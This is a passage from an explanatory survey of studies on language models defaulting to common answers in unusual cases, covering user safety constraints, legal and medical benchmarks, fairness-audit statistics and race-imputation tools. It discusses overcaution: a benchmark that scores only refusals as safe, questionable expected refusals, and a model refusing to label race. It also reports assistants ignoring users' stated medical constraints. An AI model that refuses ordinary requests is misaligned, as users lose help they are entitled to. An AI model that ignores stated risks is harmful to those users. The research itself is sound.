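The mistake is clearer when the user has already mentioned the detail that matters. In *CURATe*, Alberts, Lupu and colleagues (2024) tested ten models on conversations in which a user mentions a severe allergy, phobia, physical constraint or trauma, along with three unimportant facts. After three trivia questions, the user asks about an activity that is safe for most people but dangerous for this user. The test had five versions, each with 337 cases. A model passed if it acknowledged the danger and gave suitably careful advice.

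All the models did considerably worse when the conversation also mentioned someone who loved the activity, such as the user's partner. Mentioning three people with unrelated preferences had a much smaller effect. This suggests that the models often gave too much weight to what someone wanted and too little to the user's safety, rather than simply losing track of the user's constraint among other details. The reasoning model o1 showed the same pattern. An instruction to consider the user's personal risks helped a lot, while a general instruction to be helpful and harmless did not. The models could therefore use the information but often didn't without prompting.

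*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) puts the user's profile directly into the prompt. Its benchmark, U-SafeBench, combines 157 profiles, mostly medical conditions and criminal records, with 1,507 requests that are harmless for most people but risky for that user. For example, a pregnant user might ask a shopping assistant to order beer. The safety score, which is the share of these requests a model refuses, averaged 18.6% across 18 models and was highest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 63.8%. Models refused 42.7% of requests that risked helping with illegal or unethical acts, but only 10.3% of those that risked the user's physical health.

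In and colleagues then had 15 of the models write down what to avoid with the particular user before answering the request. This raised their average safety score from 21.3% to 28.0%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 63.8% to 83.5%. Claude's gain suggests that it already had information about many of the risks but had not applied it to the request.

Low scores here don't always mean bad advice, because the benchmark counts only refusals as safe, and a clear warning may often be better. Some of the expected refusals are also questionable, such as refusing to order margarita ingredients because the user has depression. Both benchmarks tested models from 2024 or earlier, so these results may not hold for current models.

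More recent interviews show the problem still occurs in everyday use. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled people in the United States about assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Five described an assistant ignoring a physical constraint they had stated. One had told an assistant about their muscular dystrophy while planning a diet, and when they later mentioned feeling unwell, it suggested taking a walk. Another described an injury and still got exercises that strained their wrists. Four of the 12 had experienced no disability-related failures, and the sample is too small to show how common such mistakes are.

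One participant asked which jobs would suit their access needs, and the assistant advised them to get better at handling criticism. They thought the answer was relevant but ableist, and had heard the same advice from many people. Giving the model the user's circumstances doesn't help if it has learned a common but poor response to them.

### When the common answer is a good default

The common answer works well for most people who ask a question without giving personal details. An assistant that warned about every possible condition would be tedious to use, and one that guessed a user's condition or background would often be wrong.

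Guessing from group membership is especially unreliable. If 30% of users prefer B and 40% of a minority group do, belonging to the group is evidence for B, but A is still the better guess for any member. A model that gave B to everyone in the group would be stereotyping them and would be wrong 60% of the time. If it also had to infer the group from a name or writing style, it would make mistakes about people outside the group too. A user's statement that they prefer B is much stronger evidence, and acting on it requires no assumption about the group.

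A model can make mistakes by applying true information too widely. One of Taheri and colleagues' participants had told an assistant that caregivers helped them in the morning. The assistant now adds a reminder to have the caregivers loosen the bottle cap whenever it suggests a glass of water before bed, even when no caregiver is there. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) warns that an assistant's memory of a user can also weaken safeguards by making a harmful request look legitimate.

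One of the 12 interviewees was uncomfortable with an assistant asking profiling questions, and none suggested unprompted that an assistant should ask about disability. Many gave an instruction for the task, such as asking for places a wheelchair can reach, without naming a diagnosis. Taheri and colleagues conclude that participants needed an assistant that followed such instructions more than one that knew about their disability.

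## How the error on minority cases is measured

Errors on minority cases barely affect average accuracy, so researchers look for them in other ways. They compare a model with a rule that always gives the common answer, change one detail of a case to see whether the answer changes, or score the model separately on each group.

### Comparison with always giving the common answer

A *constant predictor* gives the most common answer to every case. A model that scores no better shows no sign of using case-specific evidence. Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues (2025), in *Lawma*, ran this comparison on 260 legal tasks. In each, a model reads a US court opinion and answers a multiple-choice question, such as whether the decision overruled one of the court's own precedents. On many tasks, one answer is so common that the constant predictor would score very well. The researchers therefore discarded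 examples with the most common answer until those examples made up at most half of each task. On one task, they kept only 0.13% of the examples with that answer.

After this trimming, the constant predictor scored 40% overall. Eight large general-purpose models, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored between 70% and 78%. Some older models scored only slightly above the constant predictor or below it. Mixtral 8x7B scored 43%, a version of Mixtral adapted to legal text scored 47%, and the much smaller LegalBERT scored 24%. A model that mostly gave the most common answer would have scored close to 40%, so a majority default can't explain LegalBERT's low score.

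A model can score well overall and still do no better than the constant predictor on some tasks. Llama 3.3 70B scored 71% overall, but on 88 of the 260 tasks it was not significantly better than the constant predictor. Some tasks have only a few dozen examples, so the test could have missed a real advantage. The evidence is stronger for the task of deciding whether the lower court's decision was liberal or conservative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as the constant predictor on this task, and a model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the legal tasks, beat Claude by 30 points. The opinions therefore contained enough evidence to do much better, at least for a model that had learned how the database's coders label cases.

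A model can narrowly beat the constant predictor on accuracy and still miss every case in a minority class. In *UA-Legal-Bench*, Ovcharov (2026) had 11 models predict the outcomes of 800 Ukrainian court cases from the facts. The outcome was "granted" in 61% of the cases, so always answering "granted" would be 61% accurate. Nemotron Super 3 had the highest accuracy, 62.3%, but its *recall*, the share of a class's cases that a model finds, was 97% for "granted" and 0% for "guilty". Nova Pro found 86% of the guilty verdicts and 62% of the granted claims. Since Nova Pro recognised most guilty verdicts from the same facts, Nemotron's failure to find any looks like a default to the majority outcome.

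Macro-F1 ranks these two models the other way round. For each class,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where *precision* is the share of predictions of that class that are correct. Always answering "granted" gives that class a precision of 61%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 76%. The other five outcomes get zero, so the average is about 13%. Nemotron scored 22.7% and Nova Pro 39.4%.

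### Changing one detail of a case

Scores by class can show that a model misses rare answers, but not which details it ignored. To find those details, researchers use a *counterfactual pair*, two versions of a case that differ in one detail. The answer should change if the detail is decisive and stay the same if it is irrelevant. A fair test needs both kinds of pair, because a model that always gives the same answer would pass every test with an irrelevant detail and fail every test with a decisive one.

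An unchanged answer is harder to interpret when the detail is only moderately strong evidence. In the first section's example, the finding raised the probability of disease from 1% to 17%, so "no disease" was still the best guess. To learn whether a model used the finding, researchers would have to look at the probability it assigns to disease as well as its answer.

Counting changed answers can overstate how much a model reacts to a patient's gender, because rewording a question can also change the answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead reworded one sentence in each question, keeping its meaning, the model changed its answer to 14.1%.

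Changing a patient's gender in a text also changes some of the words, and models react to wording. Yang and colleagues therefore compare each edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text. When they applied this comparison to an earlier study, which had concluded that gender and writing style influence models' treatment decisions, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The method can still detect bias, since it found a clear gender bias when models inferred people's occupations from biographies.

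Counting changed answers is a crude measure because it misses shifts that leave the answer the same, such as a fall in its probability from 95% to 85%. Measures that compare the probabilities directly have proved far more sensitive. Recording the direction of each shift also helps, because a bias pushes answers one way, while the effects of rewording can cancel out. None of these measures shows whether a change was appropriate, as it can be when a patient's gender is relevant to the diagnosis.

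### Why gains for the worst group can mislead

When developers try to raise a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, they usually report how much worst-group accuracy has risen. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, examined how far these reported gains can be trusted. They studied *prompt optimisation*, in which a program has a language model write many versions of a prompt, tests them on labelled examples and keeps the best.

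Gemma 3 12B was prompted to detect toxicity in comments mentioning any of eight identities (CivilComments), contradictions in ten genres of text (MultiNLI) and toxic comments in six languages. The researchers compared an original prompt with prompts produced by several optimisers and with one-line edits that mainly made the model more or less strict. They calculated balanced accuracy within each group and took the lowest value.

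Balancing within groups matters because a stricter or more lenient prompt can reduce one type of error by increasing another. One optimised prompt raised accuracy on harmless comments mentioning Black people by 22 points, but the model caught only 60.8% of toxic comments about them, down from 82.4%. Balanced accuracy for this group rose only from 67.7% to 67.9%. The change could have appeared as a large improvement under the usual worst-group measure for this dataset, which treats each combination of identity and label as a separate group.

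The best of many prompts will also look better than the original by luck. Suppose each new prompt is exactly as good as the original, but measurement error makes it look 2 points better or 2 points worse with equal chance. The average measured gain of a single prompt is then zero. The better of two such prompts looks 2 points better three times in four, so its average measured gain is 1 point, and for the best of five the average is almost 1.9 points.

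Marchenko and Somov estimated this effect from their own predictions with a *bootstrap*. They drew 4,000 new test sets at random from the original examples, with repetition, and recalculated every prompt's gain on each. They then subtracted the gain measured on the original test set, which leaves only the random variation, and recorded the largest value among the prompts:

chance baseline = average over new test sets of max (recalculated gain − original gain)

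Any claimed improvement should exceed this baseline comfortably:

| | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Toxicity in six languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts compared with the original | 36 | 33 | 20 |
| Best gain for the worst group | 1.9 points | 3.8 points | 3.4 points |
| Chance baseline | 2.7 points | 1.4 points | 1.9 points |
| How often chance did at least as well | 74% | 1.4% | 13% |

On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts did worse than the best of 36 useless prompts would on average. Thirty-one of the prompts significantly changed the model's accuracy on whichever class it handled worse, but none significantly improved balanced accuracy over the whole test, and five lowered it.

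Taking the lowest score can also hide a real gain. One optimised prompt raised balanced accuracy on Amharic, the worst language under the original prompt, from 72.1% to 78.2%. Accuracy on German fell from 77.7% to 74.5%, possibly by chance, and German became the worst language. The worst-group score therefore rose by only 2.4 points, although Amharic gained 6.1. Greater strictness doesn't explain the Amharic gain, because the optimised prompt caught 85% of toxic Amharic comments, while a simple edit that raised about as many false alarms caught 76%.

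A useful check is to report the gain for the group that was worst at the start alongside the gain in the lowest group score. Another is to see whether the same group stays worst when the test examples are redrawn. On CivilComments it did so less than half the time, so it was uncertain which group was worst.

The number of groups also affects the result. On the whole MultiNLI test, 17 of the 22 optimised prompts were significantly better than the original. When Marchenko and Somov split the same examples into ten random groups and looked at the lowest score, no gain remained significant. The prompts had not changed, but each group had only a tenth of the examples, which made the measurements about three times as uncertain. A developer who finds no significant gain for real groups can use random groups of the same size to check whether the test could have detected a gain.

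Four gains for the group that initially performed worst were significant, two on Amharic and two on MultiNLI's "verbatim" genre, magazine articles about language. None replicated when the researchers ran the same prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B. One prompt that had improved accuracy on the magazine articles by 3.2 points reduced it by 3.4 points on each of these models. Four gains are too few to estimate how often gains fail to replicate, but testing a prompt on a second model cost less than $2.50 per benchmark. This is the only one of the researchers' seven recommended checks that requires new model answers. They also had reason to distrust their intuitions, since nine of the 18 predictions they had registered in advance failed and only five fully held.

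### When a model declines to answer

Marchenko and Somov dropped the few examples for which at least one prompt produced no usable answer. When a model leaves many people unlabelled, dropping them can change the result. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, tested tools that social scientists use to guess people's race from their names when records don't include it. Their sample was 19,998 voters in North Carolina, where the voter file includes self-reported race. They gave three language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, each voter's name and country.

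Haiku labelled only 50.5% of the voters who reported one of the four main categories. For most of the others it answered "Unknown", and for the rest it mainly refused to classify people by race. Its labels for these voters were correct 89.3% of the time, the highest rate of any tool. An older neural network called pyethnicity, trained on voter files, labelled everyone and was correct 78.5% of the time. Haiku's apparent lead came from labelling easier names. On the voters Haiku had labelled, pyethnicity was correct about 90.0% of the time, and on the half of voters pyethnicity was most confident about, it was correct 94.1% of the time.

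| Self-reported race | Labelled by Haiku | Haiku right, among those it labelled | Haiku right, among all | pyethnicity right, among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 32.5% | 93.9% | 30.5% | 87.7% |
| Black | 25.0% | 67.2% | 16.8% | 64.1% |
| Hispanic | 81.8% | 94.4% | 77.2% | 84.8% |
| Asian | 70.6% | 88.9% | 62.8% | 76.5% |

Haiku identified about one in six Black voters, compared with almost two in three for pyethnicity. It seems slightly better than pyethnicity at recognising Black voters when judged only on the people it labelled. In a trial with 200 voters, two other prompts raised the share of people Haiku labelled from 50% to 82%, but its accuracy on those people fell from 80% to about 60%.

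Wrong labels tend to make groups look more alike than they are. In the sample, 20.4% of White voters and 73.3% of Black voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 points. When Pipal and colleagues used each tool's single most likely category as the person's race, every tool understated this gap, by between 36% (Haiku) and 65% (a small Qwen model).

The version of the tool WRU that uses only surnames and Census data shows how this happens. It labelled 95.7% of the 5,000 White voters as White, but also 82.0% of the 5,000 Black voters. Its "White" group therefore contained 4,785 White and 4,100 Black voters, while its "Black" group contained 115 White and 830 Black voters. If the errors are unrelated to party, about 45% of the "White" group and 67% of the "Black" group would be Democrats, which shrinks the gap between them to 22 points. The measured gap was 19.5 points, partly because both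 groups also contained voters of other races.

Such labels can be the best guess about each person and still give a badly wrong total. If 30 of every 100 people with a certain surname are Black and the other 70 are White, "White" is the best guess for each, but counting the guesses gives no Black people. Counting WRU's surname labels gave a Black share of 5.5% for the sample, when the true share was 25%.

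Missing labels shrink a group's sample but don't mix groups together. If the unlabelled members of a group resemble the labelled ones, the smaller sample is the only effect. If they differ in whatever the researcher is measuring, the estimate will be wrong even when every label is correct. Black voters for whom Haiku returned "Unknown" were 55.0 years old on average, compared with 50.1 for all Black voters, so leaving them out made Black voters seem younger. White voters were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but the difference calculated from Haiku's labels was 10.3 years.

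Because the voters had reported their own race, Pipal and colleagues could separate the two sources of error:

total error = (gap using the tool's labels − true gap among labelled voters) + (true gap among labelled voters − true gap among all voters)

The first bracketed expression is the effect of wrong labels, and the second is the effect of missing labels. Missing labels caused 4.4 of the 6.0 years of error in the age gap. In the registration gap, they caused only about 4 of Haiku's 19 points of error, and wrong labels caused the rest.

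Filling in missing labels can reduce the error in one estimate and increase it in another. Using pyethnicity's labels wherever Haiku gave none almost eliminated the error in the age gap. But the added labels were for harder names and were more often wrong, so the error in the registration gap grew from 19 to 26 points. BIRDiE, a statistical method that uses probabilities of race and models race and party together, gave the best estimate of the registration gap, missing the true gap by 1.2 points. These figures come from one state and two outcomes, so they show that the biases can be large, but not how large they usually are.

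### How many examples each group needs

Suppose a model is right about 80% of one group and 75% of another. A formula in *KAISEN* (2026), which audits clinical risk models for differences between groups, can be rearranged to show how many examples it takes to detect this gap:

examples per group = 2*p*(1 − *p*) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / gap²

Detecting a 5-point accuracy gap between two groups takes about 1,100 examples per group if their accuracies average 0.775. This number comes from the formula 2*p*(1 − *p*) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05², where *p* is the average accuracy. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. A 10-point gap would need about a quarter as many examples.

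Groups are rarely the same size, and *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives guidance for this case. Extra examples from the larger group help only up to a point, because detecting the 5-point gap would require about 550 examples from the smaller group even with an unlimited number from the larger one. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that very small groups may be unable to provide conclusive evidence, however large the gap looks. For example, a system that rejects half of all applicants will reject all four members of a group about 6% of the time by chance alone.

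Medical audits often include far fewer patients than they need. *KAISEN* measured how often a model identified patients who had the outcome it was meant to predict, so only the patients with that outcome counted in each group. In simulations, 8,000 patients per group gave a 73% chance of detecting a 5-point gap, and 12,000 gave an 88% chance. None of the 78 groups in the audit had as many as 8,000 patients. The median group had 308, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

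Minority cases can be scarce even in a large dataset. Entailments with a negation word make up 0.7% of the MultiNLI training pairs, so a random sample would need about 150,000 pairs to include 1,100 of them. Researchers usually have to collect such cases deliberately to test a model on them.

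## Medical and ethical advice on altered familiar cases

Medicine is well suited to counterfactual pairs because a single detail often decides between two diagnoses, or between treating a patient and waiting. Several research groups have built tests by taking the kind of case that is common in a model's training text and changing the decisive detail.

Many of them use a term from psychology, the *Einstellung effect*, for the failure they are looking for. Abraham Luchins described the effect in 1942. Earlier experience makes thinking rigid, so that familiar features of a problem trigger a habitual method and prevent a better solution. For a language model, the earlier experience is its training text. The Einstellung effect is a majority default if the habitual answer is also the most common one in that text and the altered detail is strong enough to outweigh it. The tests below don't always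 establish both conditions.

### The surgeon who is the father

In a riddle from the 1970s, a boy and his father are in a car accident, and the surgeon at the hospital refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The surgeon is his mother, which many people miss because they don't consider that a surgeon might be a woman. Shelly Soffer and colleagues (2025) rewrote the riddle to state that the boy's father is the surgeon. Some commercial models still answered that the surgeon must be the mother, according to Mount Sinai, the New York health system where the study's two senior authors work.

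This mistake probably comes from the riddle itself, since text that begins this way nearly always ends with the mother, just as "of their own" is far more common than "of their owl". A model may also have assumed that the user had misremembered the riddle, which would often be a fair guess. A stereotype about surgeons can't explain the mistake, since it would have favoured "the father", the right answer.

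That excuse is weaker for the medical cases in the same study. In a standard problem of medical ethics, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life. The researchers changed the story so that the parents had already consented, and many models still recommended overriding their nonexistent refusal. The parents' consent was plainly stated and understanding it required no medical knowledge, so these models clearly failed to use the evidence. However, a few striking examples can't show how common such failures are, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

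### Exam questions designed to punish habit

In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the effect with 100 multiple-choice questions called mARC-QA. They wrote each question so that a familiar response would be wrong. In some, a familiar cue appears next to a fact that rules out the usual conclusion. One patient takes a blood thinner, a common cue for bleeding in the brain, but has no brain. Other questions leave out information a doctor would need, and the right choice is to ask for it. In still others, a test result is near the usual cutoff for treatment, but the patient's circumstances make that cutoff the wrong one.

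Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 (52%), DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro (50% each), and OpenAI's o1 (48%). Several others scored around or below the 20% expected from guessing. One question involved measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb. o1 chose to recheck the pressure, and its explanation mentioned special forehead cuffs, which do not exist.

These models date from around the end of 2024, so their scores don't show what current language models can do. The scores are also hard to interpret. A panel of three physicians judged the questions reasonable for a new medical graduate, so missing knowledge is a less likely explanation for the errors. But the test included no unaltered versions of the questions to show whether the models could handle the familiar cases. About half the questions also offered the option of seeking more information, so a model that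 generally tends to avoid that option would lose points even if no familiar cue misled it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that expert review doesn't prove that the questions measure the Einstellung effect.

The researchers estimated the models' confidence by asking each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days. A model that gives the same answer nearly every time should nearly always be right. Even the best models were overconfident by this measure, and smaller ones more so. Asking a model the same question again is therefore a poor way to catch this kind of error.

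On 20 of the questions, at least three of the five physicians answered incorrectly. The physicians averaged 36% on those questions and 73% on the rest. DeepSeek-R1 scored 51% on the same 20, about the same as on the whole test. It was reliably right on nine of them and reliably wrong on eight. On the nine, it seemed to have followed constraints in the question that most of the physicians overlooked.

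Kim and colleagues argue that flawed questions would have produced wavering answers instead of this decisive pattern. That argument works for ambiguous questions but not for errors in the answer key, which would make both the physicians and the model look confidently wrong. The researchers did reread the eight questions that the physicians and the model had both missed, and found no systematic flaw.

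In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers" without changing the patient's details. A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of the questions. A model that had worked out the answer from the patient's details should have noticed that it was missing.

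All six models did worse on the new versions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84% and o3-mini from 96% to 79%. Both are trained to reason at length. The other four fell by 26 to 38 points, and Llama 3.3 70B ended at 43%. All six models are again from early 2025 or before.

Bedi and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign of pattern matching. That probably explains some of it, but the new questions are also harder. A model can answer an ordinary exam question by picking the most plausible option, without having to establish that it is correct. To choose "none of the other answers", it has to reject every alternative, including treatments that are reasonable but second best. People might lose points for the same reason, but no physicians took the test for comparison. The result is therefore better evidence of how models pass exams than of whether they overlook details of a patient.

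### How far new information moves a judgment

Medical schools have an older test that more directly addresses how much weight a detail deserves. In a *script concordance test*, as *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* explains, test-takers read a short case and a hypothesis, then rate how one new piece of information changes the likelihood of the hypothesis. For instance, a patient has chest pain, the hypothesis is a blood clot in the lung, and the new information is that she had a hip operation last week. The scale usually runs from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), with 0 for no change.

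In the first section's terms, test takers estimate a rough likelihood ratio. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008) explain in *Script Concordance Tests* that the score reflects how well the ratings agree with those of a panel of experts, so there is no answer key in the ordinary sense.

McCoy and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied ciphers, gave 750 such items to ten language models and compared them with students, junior doctors and senior physicians. According to the summary in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026), even models trained to reason scored much lower than they do on multiple-choice exams. They chose −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely.

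This seems to contradict the other tests, because a model that sticks to the familiar answer gives new information too little weight, while a model that keeps choosing +2 gives it too much. The format may explain the difference. In a script concordance item, the new fact is presented separately and the model has to judge what it changes, so the model can't miss it. In an altered case, the decisive fact is one line among many familiar ones. If this explanation is right, the models' main problem with altered cases is noticing the detail, and making them more willing to revise their answers in general would help little. This is only a hypothesis, since no experiment has compared the two formats on the same facts, as far as these studies show.

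Newer models do better on related tasks. Jiang and colleagues report that in five experiments by Brodeur and colleagues (2026), an advanced model matched or exceeded several hundred physicians at reasoning under uncertainty and at deciding from written notes how urgent a case was. Those experiments tested reasoning in general and did not alter familiar cases to mislead the model.

### MedEinst and the Bias Trap Rate

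To show that a changed detail caused a model's error, researchers also need the model's answer to the original case. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, built 5,383 pairs of cases for this purpose, covering 49 diseases. They started from DDXPlus, a large collection of simulated patients with a probability for each possible diagnosis, and kept only patients whose correct diagnosis and its closest competitor had probabilities less than 0.5% apart.

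A language model then turned each patient's data into a first-person account. Next, it used the dataset's reference information to find the detail that favoured the correct diagnosis over the competitor and replace it with one typical of the competitor. Three models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) judged whether the altered case now pointed to the new diagnosis, and Chen and colleagues kept a pair if at least two of them agreed that it did. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and considered 96.1% valid.

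One pair describes a 22-year-old smoker with sudden, stabbing chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast heartbeat and low oxygen. Someone in his family has had a *pneumothorax*, or collapsed lung. In the original, he has had one himself, and the correct diagnosis is another pneumothorax. In the altered version, he has instead had a blood clot in a deep vein. Such clots can travel to the lung, so the correct diagnosis is *pulmonary embolism*, a blocked artery in the lung. The model in this example diagnosed a pneumothorax both times.

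The main score is the *Bias Trap Rate*:

Bias Trap Rate = pairs with the original solved and the old diagnosis kept / all pairs with the original solved

GPT-5 solved 54.3% of the original cases. In the altered versions of those cases, it kept the old diagnosis 51.9% of the time (its Bias Trap Rate), gave the correct new diagnosis about 29% of the time, and gave a third diagnosis in the remaining 19%.

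Chen and colleagues deliberately chose patients with two almost equally probable diagnoses. If the dataset's probabilities are right, even a perfect diagnostician would often pick the wrong one in the original case. This may help explain why even the 54.3% is far below the model's score on MedQA's four-option questions, which was 95.84% according to *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026).

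That near-tie does not by itself excuse errors on the altered case. Suppose that pneumothorax and embolism are equally probable in the original case, and that a previous pneumothorax is five times as common in patients with pneumothorax as in those with embolism. Removing that detail makes the odds 5 to 1 in favour of embolism. If a previous clot is five times as common in patients with embolism, adding it raises the odds to 25 to 1, and the altered case should be much easier than the original. If each factor were only 1.5 instead of five, the odds would be 2.25 to 1, and a sensible doctor with slightly different estimates might still prefer pneumothorax. How much of the Bias Trap Rate reflects ambiguity therefore depends on how strongly the swapped details favour one diagnosis over the other. The physicians' check is reassuring, but agreeing that a stated diagnosis is appropriate is easier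 than reaching it unaided.

The near-ties cause another problem. When two diagnoses are close, a model may get the original right because it generally favors one disease over the other. Imagine a model that diagnoses pneumothorax whenever a patient might have either pneumothorax or embolism. It would get every original whose answer is pneumothorax right and all their altered versions wrong, for a Bias Trap Rate of 100%. The originals whose answer is embolism would be excluded from the calculation because the model gets them wrong. Such a model would still be ignoring decisive evidence, but because of a fixed preference between two diseases rather than the familiarity of the original case.

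The test's construction also does not require the preferred disease to be the more common one. Chen and colleagues, however, believe frequency is the cause. They report consistently high rates for diseases such as pulmonary embolism and early HIV infection, whose symptoms overlap with those of more common conditions like influenza and anxiety. This fits the effects of text frequency described earlier, but the test did not vary frequency on its own.

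### Do stronger models do worse?

Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more susceptible to the Einstellung effect. They call this "Stronger Priors, Stronger Blindness" and suggest that a model that better captures what is usual is more likely to miss exceptions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the most originals, and both had Bias Trap Rates above 50%.

The conclusion looks much weaker once the other answers to the altered cases are included. The last three columns below divide up the pairs whose original each model solved. The share of altered cases solved follows from the published scores, and the third diagnoses are what remains:

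| Model | Originals solved | Kept the old diagnosis | Solved the altered case | Gave a third diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 45% | 66% | 16% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 43% | 29% | 27% |
| Lingshu-7B | 15% | 37% | 21% | 42% |

Lingshu-7B, a small medical model, had the lowest Bias Trap Rate of the 15 models, but it solved only 21% of the altered cases. Its rate was low because it more often gave a third diagnosis, which the Bias Trap Rate doesn't count as falling into the trap. GPT-5 did better on the altered cases and had the highest share of pairs with both answers right, 15.8%.

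The models' rates also cover different sets of questions, because each rate includes only the pairs whose originals that model solved. GPT-5's rate covers about 2,920 pairs and Lingshu-7B's about 800. GPT-5's extra pairs may well be harder. A fair comparison would use only the pairs whose originals every model solved.

Across the 15 models, the correlation between originals solved and the Bias Trap Rate is about 0.5. It falls to about 0.3 without the two smallest models, which solved very few originals. Chen and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between a model's size and its robustness. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly, but so did Baichuan-M2-32B, a medical model that solved fewer originals. The data show that being good at diagnosis did not protect models from this error, but not that it made the error worse.

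Each pair needed votes from two of the three models that served as judges, so on average the judges must have approved the new diagnosis in at least two thirds of the pairs. As diagnosticians, the same three models gave the new diagnosis in only 20% to 29% of the altered cases whose originals they had solved. Judges can be too lenient, and the two figures cover different sets of pairs, but the gap suggests that the models could often interpret the decisive detail correctly once they were told which diagnosis to consider.

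The models' written reasoning suggests something similar. In over a third of the GPT-5 errors that Chen and colleagues examined, the reasoning never mentioned the decisive detail. In the rest, GPT-5 mentioned the detail but either made little use of it or explained it away. GPT-5 itself classified the errors, and human experts checked a sample. A model's written reasoning also may not show how it reached its answer. Jiang and colleagues describe an experiment on medical questions in which deleting a single step of the reasoning changed the answer only about one time in ten.

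These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores no longer describe the best available systems. Chen and colleagues also built ECR-Agent, a diagnostic program that searches for distinguishing evidence. A later section discusses such corrections.

### Pairs written by clinicians

The pattern was different in a newer and much smaller test. For *MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians wrote 217 pairs of cases about pregnancy, birth and children's illnesses, each in the words of a patient or parent. One begins with a ten-day-old baby who was delivered by a traditional birth attendant and refuses to eat. The clinicians created the second case in each pair by changing the first as little as possible. They might replace a symptom, make it more severe, change a risk factor or the timing, or add another illness.

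Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 82% of the original cases but failed the altered versions of 25.8% of those. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 77% and 25.6%. The weakest model, GLM-5, solved 55% of the originals and failed half of the altered versions. In this test, the models that were better at ordinary diagnosis mostly did better on the altered cases too, which is the opposite of what Chen and colleagues concluded. Both leading models already have successors, so current systems would probably do better.

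Adewuyi and colleagues also call their measure the Bias Trap Rate, but they count any wrong answer to the altered case, including a third diagnosis. By that definition, GPT-5's rate on MedEinst would be 71% instead of 51.9%. GPT-5.4's 25.6% on their test therefore shouldn't be compared with the 51.9%. Even a comparison with the 71% would show little about progress between the two models, because the cases in the two tests differ so much.

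The broader definition also makes it hard to tell the Einstellung effect from ordinary error. Adewuyi and colleagues published a full breakdown for GPT-4o, which had five passages of medical reference text to consult:

| | Altered case right | Altered case wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 94 pairs | 61 pairs |
| Original wrong | 36 pairs | 26 pairs |

The Bias Trap Rate is 61 out of 155, or 39%, but GPT-4o also got 26 of the other 62 altered cases wrong, or 42%. Solving the original therefore made almost no difference to its chance of solving the altered case. GPT-4o would have had much the same Bias Trap Rate if it had made mistakes on about 40% of the altered cases at random. This does not rule out the Einstellung effect, because a model that knows one disease well should also know similar diseases well, and attachment to the first answer might have cancelled that advantage.

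The same arithmetic applies to the paper's main finding, that accuracy on single cases is 16 to 28 points higher than accuracy on both cases of a pair. Anyone who can make mistakes will get two answers right less often than one. A better test of whether models keep giving the old diagnosis would be to count how often their wrong answers match it, as MedEinst does.

Claude Opus 4.5 graded the answers, which could favour some models over others, and the test has only 217 pairs. Each model solved about 170 of the originals, so the tiny difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is not meaningful. The clinicians' authorship is still a strength, because the test does not rely on a language model to identify the decisive detail.

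### Settling on one diagnosis too early

A doctor who saw the young man with chest pain would probably keep both pneumothorax and embolism on the list of possible diagnoses, the *differential diagnosis*, until tests had ruled one out, because either could kill him. Dropping the alternatives too soon, called *premature closure*, can do harm even when the favoured diagnosis is the best guess, because a less likely disease may still be probable enough to need a test.

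*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 cases from a medical manual. The cases revealed information in stages, from the patient's story to test results and treatment. At the first stage, the models had to select every diagnosis worth considering, and they often failed on more than 80% of these questions. They did best on the final diagnosis. Rao and colleagues conclude that language models settle on a single answer when they should still be considering several.

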